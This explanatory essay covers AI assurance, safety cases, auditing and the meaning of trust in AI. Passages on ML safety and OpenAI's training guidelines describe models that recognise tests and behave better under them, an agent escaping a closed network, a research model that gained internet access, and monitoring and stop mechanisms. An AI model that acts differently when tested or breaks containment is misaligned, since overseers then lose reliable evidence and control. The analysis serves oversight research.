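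They propose keeping general standards for shared terms and adding detailed ones for each field, along with a public repository where providers can suggest new tests. This would suit robustness, which depends heavily on context. However, providers would have an incentive to suggest tests that their own products pass. A standards committee would also still have to decide how much worse a system may perform for one group than for another, which is not a purely technical question. Copyright restricts access to existing standards too, so a rejected job applicant may have to pay to read the definition of robustness that the employer's software had to meet.

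The EU responded to the delay by postponing the obligations. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the late standards as one reason. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before Article 15 would have begun to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems such as hiring software. The National Law Review reports that the new date for these systems is 2 December 2027. The law firm CMS gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. Machinery now follows a separate route. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, and these are also due to apply by August 2028.

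Until then, providers have to prepare without knowing what will count as sufficient robustness. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist with a question about what numerical threshold corresponds to the appropriate level of robustness. Article 15 contains no such number. A provider could answer with a certified radius, a success rate against known attacks or a drop in accuracy on another country's CVs, which all measure different properties.

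The Digital Omnibus also shows that lawmakers can be more specific when they have one kind of failure in mind. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider whose system was not intended for this must still have reasonable safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. According to the regulation's introductory text, the safeguards should match the state of the art and prevent or sufficiently reduce such output, even when users try to get round them in foreseeable ways that require no significant technical modification. The regulation does not use the term "robustness" for this requirement, but it specifies what must not happen, which attempts the safeguards have to withstand and, more loosely, how much failure is tolerable.

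## How "assurance" moved from safety engineering to ethical claims

In safety engineering, assurance means justified confidence that a stated claim about a system is true in a stated setting. For example, a company that builds safeguards into an AI system has to convince a regulator, a customer or its own board that they work. ML safety researchers borrowed the word for ways of monitoring and stopping a running system. Ethics researchers later borrowed the engineers' method of argument, and governments now also use the word for an industry.

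### Claim, argument and evidence

An assurance case is a document in which engineers give the reasons for their confidence in a system. It contains a claim about the system and the setting in which that claim holds, evidence from tests, measurements and inspections, and an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim. If the claim is that the system is acceptably safe, engineers call the document a safety case.

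Suppose a factory claims that a robot arm will not hit a worker who walks into its enclosure. The argument is that opening the gate cuts the power, and the arm then stops before a walking person can reach it. Engineers have measured that the arm stops within 0.4 seconds and can get no closer than 1.2 metres to the gate. A worker walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.64 metres in that time, so the evidence supports the claim.

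Writing the case down also helps critics. One might point out that the engineers measured the stopping time with an empty gripper, and that the arm would take longer to stop with a heavy load. Another might ask what happens if the gate switch fails. A third might notice that the claim covers only people who walk in through the gate, not a technician who is already inside when a colleague restarts the arm.

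A safety case is little use if nobody reads it critically. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

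An assurance case needs a definite claim, because an auditor who has to check whether a chatbot "is safe" doesn't know what to test. When a US government agency asked whether accountability practices for AI can work without legal standards, the security firm Trail of Bits answered that they can, but only insofar as they assess claims that developers have already specified.

### Monitoring and understanding

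In 2018, DeepMind's researchers used "assurance" to mean monitoring and intervention. In a factory, this would cover a camera that tracks a robot arm and a button that stops it. CSET used the word to refer to whether operators can understand the system, which would cover a display that shows why the arm is about to move.

A safety engineer would welcome the camera, the button and the display as parts of the system, but someone would still have to claim that they prevent injuries and support that claim with evidence. A stop button is useful only if somebody presses it in time, and an operator may understand exactly why the arm hit a worker without having been able to prevent it.

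People can also have good reason for confidence in a machine that nobody fully understands. If a system fails on a proportion p of the occasions when people need it, the chance that it passes n independent tests is

(1 − p)^n.

A system that fails on average once in 1,000 uses has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. So a system that passes them all probably fails less often than that. This calculation requires no knowledge of how the system works, but it assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way in both.

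ML safety researchers doubt that a very capable model will behave the same way in testing and in use, because it may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. If so, passing 3,000 tests proves much less, and researchers need evidence from inside the model or from watching it at work. That is a good reason to care so much about monitoring and understanding models, but calling these methods "assurance" made it easier to forget the claim they were supposed to support. It also changed the word's meaning from the one used in engineering, the confidence of people who have examined a case (sometimes regulators who never touch the machine), to something that a system or its control room can have.

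### Khlaaf's argument that alignment is not safety

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a position paper for Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) makes the more serious charge that ML researchers have confused safety with systems doing what their designers intended.

Khlaaf starts from the engineering idea of a system requirement, a statement of what a system must do to satisfy somebody's intent or needs. She then quotes a definition of value alignment, according to which people should design AI systems whose goals and behaviour reliably match human values. What people intend and need depends on their values, so she concludes that value alignment is one kind of system requirement.

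In safety engineering, Khlaaf's field, safety means preventing a system from affecting its environment in a harmful or undesirable way. Engineers look for harms that could occur even if the system meets its specification, then add safety requirements to make those harms rarer or less severe. Showing that a system does what its makers intended therefore doesn't show that it is safe. Khlaaf argues that confusing the two has allowed AI developers to "abdicate safety".

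Her example is an automated car. One system requirement is that the car gets into the correct lane for an approaching turn. An associated safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make any other road user travelling at a legal speed accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

Suppose the car is travelling at 24 metres per second and is about to move in front of a van travelling at 30. If the van brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it takes three seconds to slow to the car's speed and gets 9 metres closer in the process. If the van driver takes a second to react, the van gets another 6 metres closer. If the gap is less than about 15 metres, changing lanes would therefore satisfy the system requirement but break the safety requirement. The system requirement expresses the wishes of the passenger, who might be happy with the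 lane change even though it puts the van driver at risk.

Khlaaf adds that good intentions do not remove the need for hazard analysis. Even if developers define alignment to include avoiding harm, complex systems fail in ways that nobody has foreseen. An AI that cares about everyone could still cause harm by mistake, for example by misjudging the speed of a van.

ML safety researchers can reply that a wrong objective is itself a hazard. Khlaaf defines a hazard as a condition that can lead a system to cause harm, and a badly chosen reward fits this definition. The boat that crashed into others while collecting points is a harmless example. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues put wrong objectives at the top of their list of accident problems because such objectives could hurt people. Khlaaf's account of safety is consistent with this reply, since it covers harm from the intent itself as well as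 harm from failures to carry it out. But she also writes that alignment should not count as a subset of safety, which seems too strong because at least some alignment research consists of finding and removing hazards.

The reply is stronger for a language model than for a car. Engineers could enforce the limit of 2 metres per second squared with a separate device that blocks unsafe lane changes. A rule against helping a poisoner is much harder to separate from the model, because the model has to recognise what the user is trying to do. Developers mostly train such rules into the model, and whether the model follows them is a question about alignment. Evidence of alignment may therefore be an essential part of a safety case, but it can't replace the safety case, which also has to deal with mistakes, misuse and harm to bystanders.

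Khlaaf has a similar complaint about "red teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term to mean probing a language model for harmful outputs, which Khlaaf thinks is closer to what engineers call boundary or stress testing. She worries that borrowed terms suggest rigour the work lacks, and so give people a false sense of assurance.

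### A stated setting for general-purpose models

An engineer's claim that a system is safe should specify the conditions it covers. For automated cars, makers list the conditions the car was designed for in an operational design domain. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Khlaaf proposes extending this idea to other AI systems, with a description organised into five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a problem enters, the legally protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake.

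Assessors go through the categories looking for hazards. One of Khlaaf's examples is a program that detects skin cancer from images. The application is human health, the problem enters through the training data, and the protected characteristic is race. If the data contain too few images of darker skin, the program may classify a cancer as benign. In her sample table, she codes this hazard 2B, where 2 means critical severity and B means it will probably occur.

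Her categories include people whom most definitions of assurance leave out, such as data labellers. One hazard she lists is the distress of a worker who has to read hateful material about their own gender identity, which may occur even when the product works perfectly for its users. A safety engineer's table can thus record harms that ethics researchers study.

General-purpose models are difficult to assure this way because people can use them for almost anything. Khlaaf compares them with aircraft. Aviation authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. She recommends assessing a model separately for each intended use. By this standard, nobody can assure the claim that a language model is safe in general, but a company might assure a narrower claim about a tool that uses the model to sort job applications.

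The first of two remaining difficulties is estimating probability. For conventional systems, engineers decide how often a protective function may fail when needed, then build it carefully enough to meet that target. Khlaaf concedes that nobody knows how to do this for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Her paper doesn't cover how to estimate likelihood, so her table can show which hazards to deal with first but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

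The other difficulty is that a capable AI agent may leave its intended setting. A driver can take an ordinary car outside its operational design domain, for example into snow, but the car does not leave that domain on its own. An agent meant to work inside a closed computer network might find a way onto the internet, and an argument that assumed a closed network would no longer apply.

### Ethical assurance

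In *Ethical assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2022) examined existing ways of auditing algorithms, found gaps in them, and proposed extending engineers' assurance cases from safety to ethical goals. A project team would state its ethical goals as claims and gather reasons and evidence for them during design, development and deployment.

Specific ethical claims have a clear advantage over a list of principles. A company that says it values fairness gives critics nothing to check, but if it claims that its software treats equally qualified men and women alike, an applicant can ask how the company knows this and who decided which applicants were equally qualified.

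Burr and Leslie worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, which built this approach into its Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform. *More than a checklist exercise*, a blog post from the London Office of Technology and Innovation, explains that teams can use the platform to publish their cases openly. The post, to which Burr contributed, presents assurance as a way to understand and communicate a project's limits as well as to meet criteria. Publishing a case lets outsiders look for its weakest step, but a team with an embarrassing case has little reason to publish it.

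At the University of York, Zoe Porter, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues have developed a reusable pattern for ethical arguments. They start from four principles familiar in medical ethics (justice, doing good, avoiding harm and respecting people's autonomy) and add transparency to support all four. The argument about justice brings the others together, because it concerns whether a system's benefits, its remaining risks and its limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone the system affects.

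Suppose a delivery robot saves thousands of customers a few minutes each but makes a pavement dangerous for one blind resident. A team that follows the York pattern has to consider the resident separately and explain why the risk to them is acceptable. The pattern doesn't define a fair distribution of benefits and risks.

### A small case for "this hiring tool is fair"

Suppose a logistics company uses a tool to shortlist applicants for warehouse jobs, and recruiters interview the people on the shortlist. The company wants to claim that the tool is fair, but that is too vague to test. It therefore makes the narrower claim that, for its warehouse jobs, qualified men's and qualified women's chances of being shortlisted differ by no more than five percentage points.

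The company tests the tool on 1,000 past applications, 600 from men and 400 from women. Experienced recruiters, who don't know the applicants' sex, judge 300 of the men and 120 of the women to be qualified. The tool shortlists 240 of those men and 96 of those women, which is 80 per cent of each group. It also shortlists 30 unqualified men and 28 unqualified women, 10 per cent of each.

The rates match exactly, but the sample is too small to prove the claim. With only 120 qualified women, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8.5 points in favour of men to 8.5 in favour of women. The company would need about 2,900 applications to narrow this to five points either way.

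The tool looks fair by one measure and unfair by two others. It shortlists 270 of the 600 men (45 per cent) and 124 of the 400 women (31 per cent). The women's rate is 69 per cent of the men's, and a rule of thumb in US employment guidelines treats anything below four-fifths as a warning of discrimination. The shortlisted men are also more likely to be qualified, at 89 per cent compared with 77 per cent of the shortlisted women.

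The company can't adjust the tool to satisfy all three measures. For each group,

p × t = s × v,

where p is the share of the group who are qualified, t is the share of qualified people who reach the shortlist, s is the share of the whole group who reach it, and v is the share of shortlisted people who are qualified. Both sides give the share of the group who are qualified and shortlisted. For men this is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and for women 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Since p differs between men and women, t, s and v cannot all be equal unless the tool shortlists no qualified people at all.

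The company therefore has to decide which measure matters most. It could argue for the one that gives a qualified woman the same chance as a qualified man. A critic could ask why fewer women count as qualified. Perhaps the recruiters required a forklift certificate, and local employers have mostly paid for men to take the course. The tool would then reproduce an earlier unfairness while passing the company's test. Researchers could find out who paid for whose course, but this would not establish whether the company has a duty to make up for that unfairness.

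| Step in the case | Evidence or reasons for it | What still needs a value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified men and women reach the shortlist at nearly the same rate | A trial with about 2,900 applications | Whether a gap of five points is small enough |
| The recruiters are right about who is qualified | Records of how well their past choices did the job | What counts as doing the job well |
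| Recruiters make the final decision themselves | Observation of recruiters at work | How much of the decision a person ought to make |
| Equal chances for qualified people are what fairness requires | Moral reasons, and the views of applicants and staff | Which idea of fairness to adopt |

Khlaaf warns that developers often put a person "in the loop" without saying what that person is supposed to do, and the list of roles she uses includes "warm body". A recruiter who interviews everyone on a hiring tool's shortlist but never looks at the other applications has no influence over whom the tool leaves out.

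No measurement can establish the last step. The company could show that it consulted applicants and that most agreed, but this is evidence about their opinions and the company's procedure. The majority might be wrong or not include the people who lose most. A record of the consultation is still valuable because a later critic can see who took part and what they objected to.

Engineers also make value judgements, such as how much risk to factory workers is tolerable, and the law in many countries gives them a standard to use. But people largely agree that a robot arm should not hit anyone, while they disagree about what makes a shortlist fair. The format of an assurance case can hide this difference, because "fairness requires equal chances for qualified people" and "the arm stops within 0.4 seconds" appear in similar boxes on the same diagram. Teams that use ethical assurance should mark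 which steps are moral positions and say who chose them.

### Safety cases for training an AI

Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to use safety cases for the training process. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines published on 28 September 2026, defines safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk" and argues that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and admitted that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new kinds of complexity emerge as models become more capable.

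According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, each case should cover training the model to be aligned, containing it in an isolated environment, and monitoring it. Developers should look for flawed training tasks that reward cheating, track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour, and keep tamper-proof records of its actions. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alarm within a set time, the training run should stop automatically.

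The guidelines also address the bias Leveson described. Someone from another team looks for holes in the case and separately estimates the risk in a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to check whether the argument holds. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run.

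That plan matters because OpenAI had just seen an assumption of this kind fail. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It published the guidelines during this pause. A safety case for a contained model relies on the containment, which the model itself may be able to break.

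In November, OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes protections for three stages: isolated environments during research, close monitoring while staff use a model, and safeguards against misuse after release. The company requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. It also reported that a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

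The 35-second figure connects the ML safety sense of assurance with the engineering one. A central stop system is the kind of intervention DeepMind's researchers had in mind, and OpenAI can also use its stopping time as evidence in a case, as the factory did with the robot arm. But the factory knew how far the worker could walk in 0.4 seconds. OpenAI would have to show how much damage a model could do in 35 seconds, and how long people would take to notice that they should order the stop, which could be much longer than 35 seconds.

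OpenAI's safety cases are designed to be arguments in the engineering sense. They differ from nuclear safety cases mainly in who has to accept them. A nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator that can refuse permission to run the plant, whereas the OpenAI leaders with a veto work for the company that wants to train the model. They may use the veto conscientiously, but outsiders have to trust that they do unless they can read the case.

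### Assurance as a service

In Britain, "assurance" has become the name of a market. A 2021 roadmap from the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation traced assurance services to accountancy, where an outside auditor checks a company's books, so the word has a second origin alongside safety engineering. Government guidance from 2024 defines AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems, meaning the properties that justify trusting them. Later that year, the government counted more than 500 companies in Britain that supplied AI assurance.

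The definition is broad enough to include a safety case, a bias test, a certificate or a consultant's report. British public bodies can also assess themselves. GDS's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025) introduced an ethics framework with a self-assessment tool, and David Leslie, Burr's co-author, welcomed it. Self-assessment can help a team notice problems, but it gives outsiders little reason for confidence if nobody else checks the answers.

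Trail of Bits launched an AI assurance business a week after it published Khlaaf's paper, announcing it in *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023). Paid assurance can be useful, since a specialist firm may find hazards that a developer's own staff would miss. But customers generally prefer a favourable report, and a firm that wants to keep them has a reason to provide one. Trail of Bits itself told the US government to treat independence as a pillar of auditing.

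Buyers also have to know what they are paying for. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, found that few existing resources for evaluating AI cover both the process of building a system and its results, and few guide an assessor through the whole assessment. In the hiring case, an assessor who examined only the process might approve of the company's consultation and miss that the tool shortlisted 45 per cent of men and 31 per cent of women. One who examined only the results would not learn about the forklift certificates. Kim and colleagues built a prototype framework to fill this gap and have begun to test it.

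*AI Assurance* (2024), from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, treats assurance as a repeatable process. It notes that AI systems interact with other systems and involve human values in ways that are hard to predict. A single audit is unlikely to be enough, because a report on last month's model may not apply to this month's.

### The auditors due by 31 December

The largest test of outside auditing so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed with the White House on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or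 evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that oversees the other three layers.

At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that the companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December. This could mean that both the team and the auditor will monitor the models, or that only the auditor will. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, assigns the monitoring to the auditors in the headline but lists it under the internal team in a table of deadlines.

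Assessing controls and monitoring models are different jobs. Suppose a company has a filter that should block 99 per cent of requests for help with biological weapons. An auditor assessing this control would test the filter and might confirm the figure. Someone monitoring model safety, in the sense ML safety researchers gave "assurance" in 2018, would watch what the model does from day to day and raise an alarm when something goes wrong. Neither job includes deciding whether 99 per cent is enough, but the company would have to defend that figure in a safety case.

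The auditor's job, as described in September, is an inspection that the companies buy as a service. The companies have not agreed to write an argument that their models are safe, although OpenAI's safety cases could give its auditor one to examine. An inspection also needs a standard, and the companies' minimum internal standards are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after they are due to hire the auditors. Hiring early could be sensible, since an auditor has a lot to learn about each company. But an auditor who helps write the standards would later have to judge their own work, a conflict that rules for financial auditors try to prevent.

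Stan points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. According to Mascellino, Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. A company that disliked an auditor's findings could look for another auditor, and the companies have not publicly committed to a standard for judging whether findings are serious.

State law may eventually fill part of this gap. OpenAI has announced support for two California bills, one on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. Standards for auditors could determine who is competent and independent enough to do the work. Companies would still have to state what they claim about their models, and in which settings, before an auditor could tell the public whether to believe those claims.

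## Whether "trust" describes the user or the system

An auditor's report can give people a reason to trust an AI system, but some will stay wary whatever the report finds, and others trusted the system before anyone inspected it. Human factors researchers therefore use "trust" for the user's attitude. Policymakers and ML researchers more often write about "trustworthy AI", which describes the system, and many papers use both senses without distinguishing them.

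### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Research on trust in machines is older than modern AI. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) report in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* that, by the 1980s, researchers had found that people often followed computerised advice even when it was clearly wrong. In 1987, Bonnie Muir proposed a model of how people could adjust their trust to suit a machine.

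The most common definition of trust in AI research comes from a 2004 paper on automation by John Lee and Katrina See, who defined it as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) quote this definition in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*. A pilot who lets the autopilot land in fog trusts it in this sense, but someone who uses a calculator to add two and two does not, because they already know the answer.

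Trustworthiness is a property of the system. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) defines it in two ways in the same table, as the property of an AI that leads a person to trust it and as the property that justifies trusting it. A medical chatbot's confident tone may lead people to trust it even if nothing justifies that trust. Its low error rate may also justify trust without anyone noticing. The definition based on justification is more useful, because under the other one a system could become trustworthy just by sounding confident.

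Reliance is behaviour, so people can rely on a system they don't trust. A doctor relies on an AI's prediction when she accepts it, and a warehouse worker relies on a scheduling program when she rearranges her life around it. Scharowski and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Workload, self-confidence and the risk involved in a task also affect whether people rely on a system.

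| | Trust | Trustworthiness | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it? | An attitude | Properties that justify trust | Behaviour |
| Who or what has it? | The user | The system, and often the organisation behind it | The user |
| How could a researcher study it in a translation app? | Ask travellers how confident they are in the app when a mistake would matter | Have a translator check the app's output | Count how often travellers act on a translation without checking it |

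### One hundred choices

Lee and See argued that people's trust in a system should match what it can do, and they called this match calibration. People misuse systems they trust too much and neglect useful ones they trust too little.

Suppose an AI advises people on 100 decisions, each with two options, and is right in 80 of them. A user who always follows it gets 80 right. Another user follows 78 of the 80 right answers and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so this user gets 78 + 15 = 93 right while following the AI less often.

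In general, if the AI is right in a share a of cases, and the user follows a share h of its right answers and a share f of its wrong ones, the user is right in a share

a·h + (1 − a)·(1 − f)

of cases. Here that is 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.93. The user beats the AI if they catch more wrong answers than they throw away right ones, in this case 15 against 2.

Following the AI less often does not help by itself. The second user followed it 83 times, but someone who followed 83 answers chosen at random would get only about 70 right. Knowing the AI's overall accuracy does not help much either. A user who knew it was right 80 per cent of the time, and so followed 80 answers chosen at random, would get 68 right, fewer than by always following it.

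Users therefore need a way to tell which answers are wrong. They might have information the AI lacks, or know which kinds of cases it handles badly. Lee and See's model has a separate term, resolution, for how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in what a system can do.

Peters and Visser conclude that users need a healthy amount of distrust as well as trust. Encouraging trust may help someone who keeps rejecting good advice, but users can only catch bad advice if they can find reasons not to rely on it. An explanation of a decision can supply such reasons. If it reveals that a hiring tool rejected an applicant because of the font in their CV, the recruiter should trust the tool less. Peters and Visser point out that developers of explanation methods usually say they aim to increase trust. By that measure, an explanation that revealed the font problem would have failed.

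### What researchers measure

Researchers have counted both attitudes and behaviour as trust. Scharowski and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Lai and Tan measured trust as the percentage of the AI's predictions that people followed, and found that showing people the relevant words and examples increased it. Cheng and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure trust in an algorithm for university admissions. They found that explanations of the algorithm improved understanding but did not change trust. The two findings may both be correct despite their apparent conflict, because Lai and Tan measured reliance and Cheng and colleagues measured an attitude.

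Another common measure, weight of advice, also captures reliance. It divides the change in a person's estimate by the change needed to match the AI's. If someone values a house at £200,000, the AI says £240,000, and the person settles on £230,000, the weight of advice is 30,000 / 40,000 = 0.75. A person could score 0.75 because they trusted the AI or because they had no time to think.

Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, examined how common such problems are. They collected 1,156 empirical articles published from 2000 to 2023, then read the 128 most cited across disciplines, choosing the most cited in each. In 56 of these, the researchers applied no theoretical model of trust. Only six contained hypotheses about trust in AI derived from a theory of trust. In 88, the researchers measured trust just once, so they could not observe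 people adjusting their trust with experience, as calibration requires.

The most cited article introduced LIME, a popular method for explaining a model's predictions. Its title begins "Why Should I Trust You?", but Benk and colleagues found that the article never defines trust. The second most cited article, a study of self-driving cars, used questions adapted from research on online shopping. Participants rated how much they agreed that such a car is dependable, that it is reliable, and that overall they could trust it. The first two statements describe the car, while the last describes the participant's attitude.

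Exploratory studies without a theory can be valuable in a new field, but this field was more than 20 years old. Highly cited papers may not be typical of the rest, but Lee and See's paper, the most cited reference, appeared in about a quarter of the 1,156 articles. Benk and colleagues found that researchers often cite such works in their introductions but do not return to them when they interpret their results, and ask whether "trust" has become simply a convenient word.

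### Testing the most popular questionnaire

A standard questionnaire would make results easier to compare, and the most popular one comes from Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000). It has 12 statements, seven expressing trust and five expressing distrust, which people rate from 1 to 7. Jian and colleagues found that the two sets of ratings were strongly negatively correlated (about −0.95), so they treated trust and distrust as two ends of one scale. AI researchers adopted the questionnaire, often changing "system" to "AI", and rarely checked whether it still worked.

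Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested this in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, with 1,485 participants in the United States. Each participant watched two short videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, in which one system performed well and the other badly. The bad chatbot stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing.

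The questionnaire distinguished good systems from bad ones. The good chatbot received an average trust rating of 4.6 and the bad one 2.0, and the results for the cars were similar. But a statistical model with a single scale fitted the answers poorly, scoring 0.89 on a common index of fit where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.95. A model with separate scales for trust and distrust scored 0.95, though it still missed the recommended value on another index. Trust and distrust were correlated at −0.70, so people who trusted a system more usually distrusted it less, with many exceptions.

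Combining the trust and distrust scales can hide differences between users. A newcomer who has formed no opinion of a chatbot might rate every statement 2. An experienced user who trusts its poems but always checks its references might rate every statement 6. If a researcher reverses the distrust ratings and averages all 12, as many do, the newcomer scores 3.7 and the experienced user 4.3. Both scores are near the middle of the scale, although only the experienced user has learned when to rely on the chatbot.

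The two scales might partly reflect how the questions are worded. People sometimes misread negative statements or answer them carelessly, which can make one attitude look like two. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this and say their study does not settle whether trust and distrust are separate, but they still advise against a combined score.

The participants were also not vulnerable to the AI. They rated the bad car's behaviour as very risky, at 89 out of 100 on average, but the danger was to a pedestrian in a staged video. By Lee and See's definition, they were judging whether the car was trustworthy, not trusting it. The questionnaire may work just as well for passengers in a moving car, but this experiment could not establish that.

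### "Trustworthy AI" in European policy

The European Commission's expert group used "trustworthy" to describe AI itself in its 2019 guidelines. Besides the three components that include robustness, it set out four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It then turned these into seven requirements, which Ferrario lists:

- human agency and oversight
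- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and proper management of data
- transparency
- diversity and fair treatment, without discrimination
- the well-being of society and the environment
- accountability

None of the seven requirements is about whether people trust the system, and some are not properties of software. Accountability, for example, includes redress for people a system has harmed, and a trained model cannot pay compensation or reopen a case. The expert group's "AI" therefore has to include the organisation that runs it.

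The introductory text of the AI Act refers to the guidelines, and Ferrario finds that the seven requirements also shaped the binding rules for high-risk systems. A provider must show that such a system meets those rules before selling it. The provider can therefore document trustworthiness in this sense before the system has any users.

The US standards agency NIST has defined a trustworthy entity as one for which "sufficient evidence exists to support its claimed trustworthiness". Jade Alglave, a computer scientist at the chip designer Arm and University College London, quotes this definition in a column on AI agents. It makes trustworthiness depend on the kind of evidence that belongs in an assurance case. An untested medical device would not be trustworthy by this definition, even if it worked perfectly.

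### Scores without users

ML researchers usually measure trustworthiness by testing a model. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey by Liu and colleagues that divides the trustworthiness of language models into seven dimensions. These include safety, fairness, robustness, how well a model explains its reasoning and how well it keeps to social norms. Researchers prepare test data for each dimension and evaluate the model's answers, which they can do without involving users.

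This is a reasonable way to study a property of the system. An engineer can test whether a lift cable will hold without asking how passengers feel. But many AI systems only give advice, and their results depend on what people do with it. In the example of 100 choices, a benchmark would score the AI at 80 per cent whether its users got 70, 80 or 93 decisions right.

A benchmark could even rank the worse adviser higher. Suppose a second AI is right in 85 of the 100 cases, but its mistakes look exactly like its correct answers. Users with no other information would do best to follow it every time, and they would get 85 right. The first AI would score lower on the benchmark, but if its mistakes were easy to recognise, its users could get 93 right.

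Andrea Ferrario, the philosopher whose triage example appeared earlier, goes furthest in defining trustworthiness by the system alone. In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), he treats it as a set of capabilities that a system must maintain to work correctly in its context, and uses it to decide whether a retrained system is still the same one. Users are part of that context and so help determine which capabilities are required, but their confidence in the system doesn't affect whether it is trustworthy.

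*I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love* (Alglave, 2026) starts from the user instead. Alglave imagines her grandmother, who is not good with technology, renewing a passport through an AI agent. She argues that only her grandmother can grant her trust, so engineers can at most offer her reasons to rely on the agent. Alglave lists ten possible kinds of reason, including that the agent collects only the facts it needs and that a person can take over if it fails. Engineers could build and test some of these without any user, but others, such as a practical way to challenge a rejected application, depend on the passport office.

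### Trust in a contract

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) use the idea of a contract to connect the user's attitude with the system's properties. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that people trust an AI to do something in particular, such as give correct answers or treat applicants of different races alike, rather than trusting it in general. They call this expectation a contract, even if it is unwritten, and want researchers to state it explicitly.

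An AI model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract. A person trusts the model to keep the contract if they believe it is capable of doing so and accept being vulnerable to what it does. A person who sees no risk is not trusting the model.

Jacovi and colleagues suggest using the seven European requirements as a source of contracts. A lender could then claim its credit-scoring model protects applicants' data without claiming it is trustworthy in every other way. The contract also depends on who is trusting the model. A loan officer is vulnerable to applicants who fail to repay, and an applicant to an undeserved refusal, so the same model could satisfy one contract but not the other.

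Stating the contract can explain why people lose trust in a system whose accuracy has not changed. In Ferrario's hospital, some clinicians said they no longer trusted the triage program after it was retrained, although it was as accurate as before. The program was supposed to explain what would have changed a patient's priority. After the updates, clinicians noticed that the explanations for different patients had become so alike that they were no use in conversations with families. The program no longer met the contract about explanations, even though it still met the one about accuracy.

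Contracts also clarify what it means to trust a model to be correct. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that is right only half the time but does much better for some groups than others. Suppose it correctly predicts repayment for 45 of 50 salaried applicants but only 5 of 50 self-employed ones. A loan officer who knew this could follow the model for salaried applicants, reverse its predictions for self-employed ones, and be right in 90 cases out of 100. The model would be no more accurate, but the officer would know when to expect a correct answer.

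In their terms, trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. A company with a large budget may produce both a good model and an attractive interface. If users trust the model because of the interface, their trust is unwarranted, even if the model deserves it. Researchers can test this by measuring users' trust, secretly making the model worse or better, and measuring again. If trust doesn't change, something other than the model's quality is causing it.

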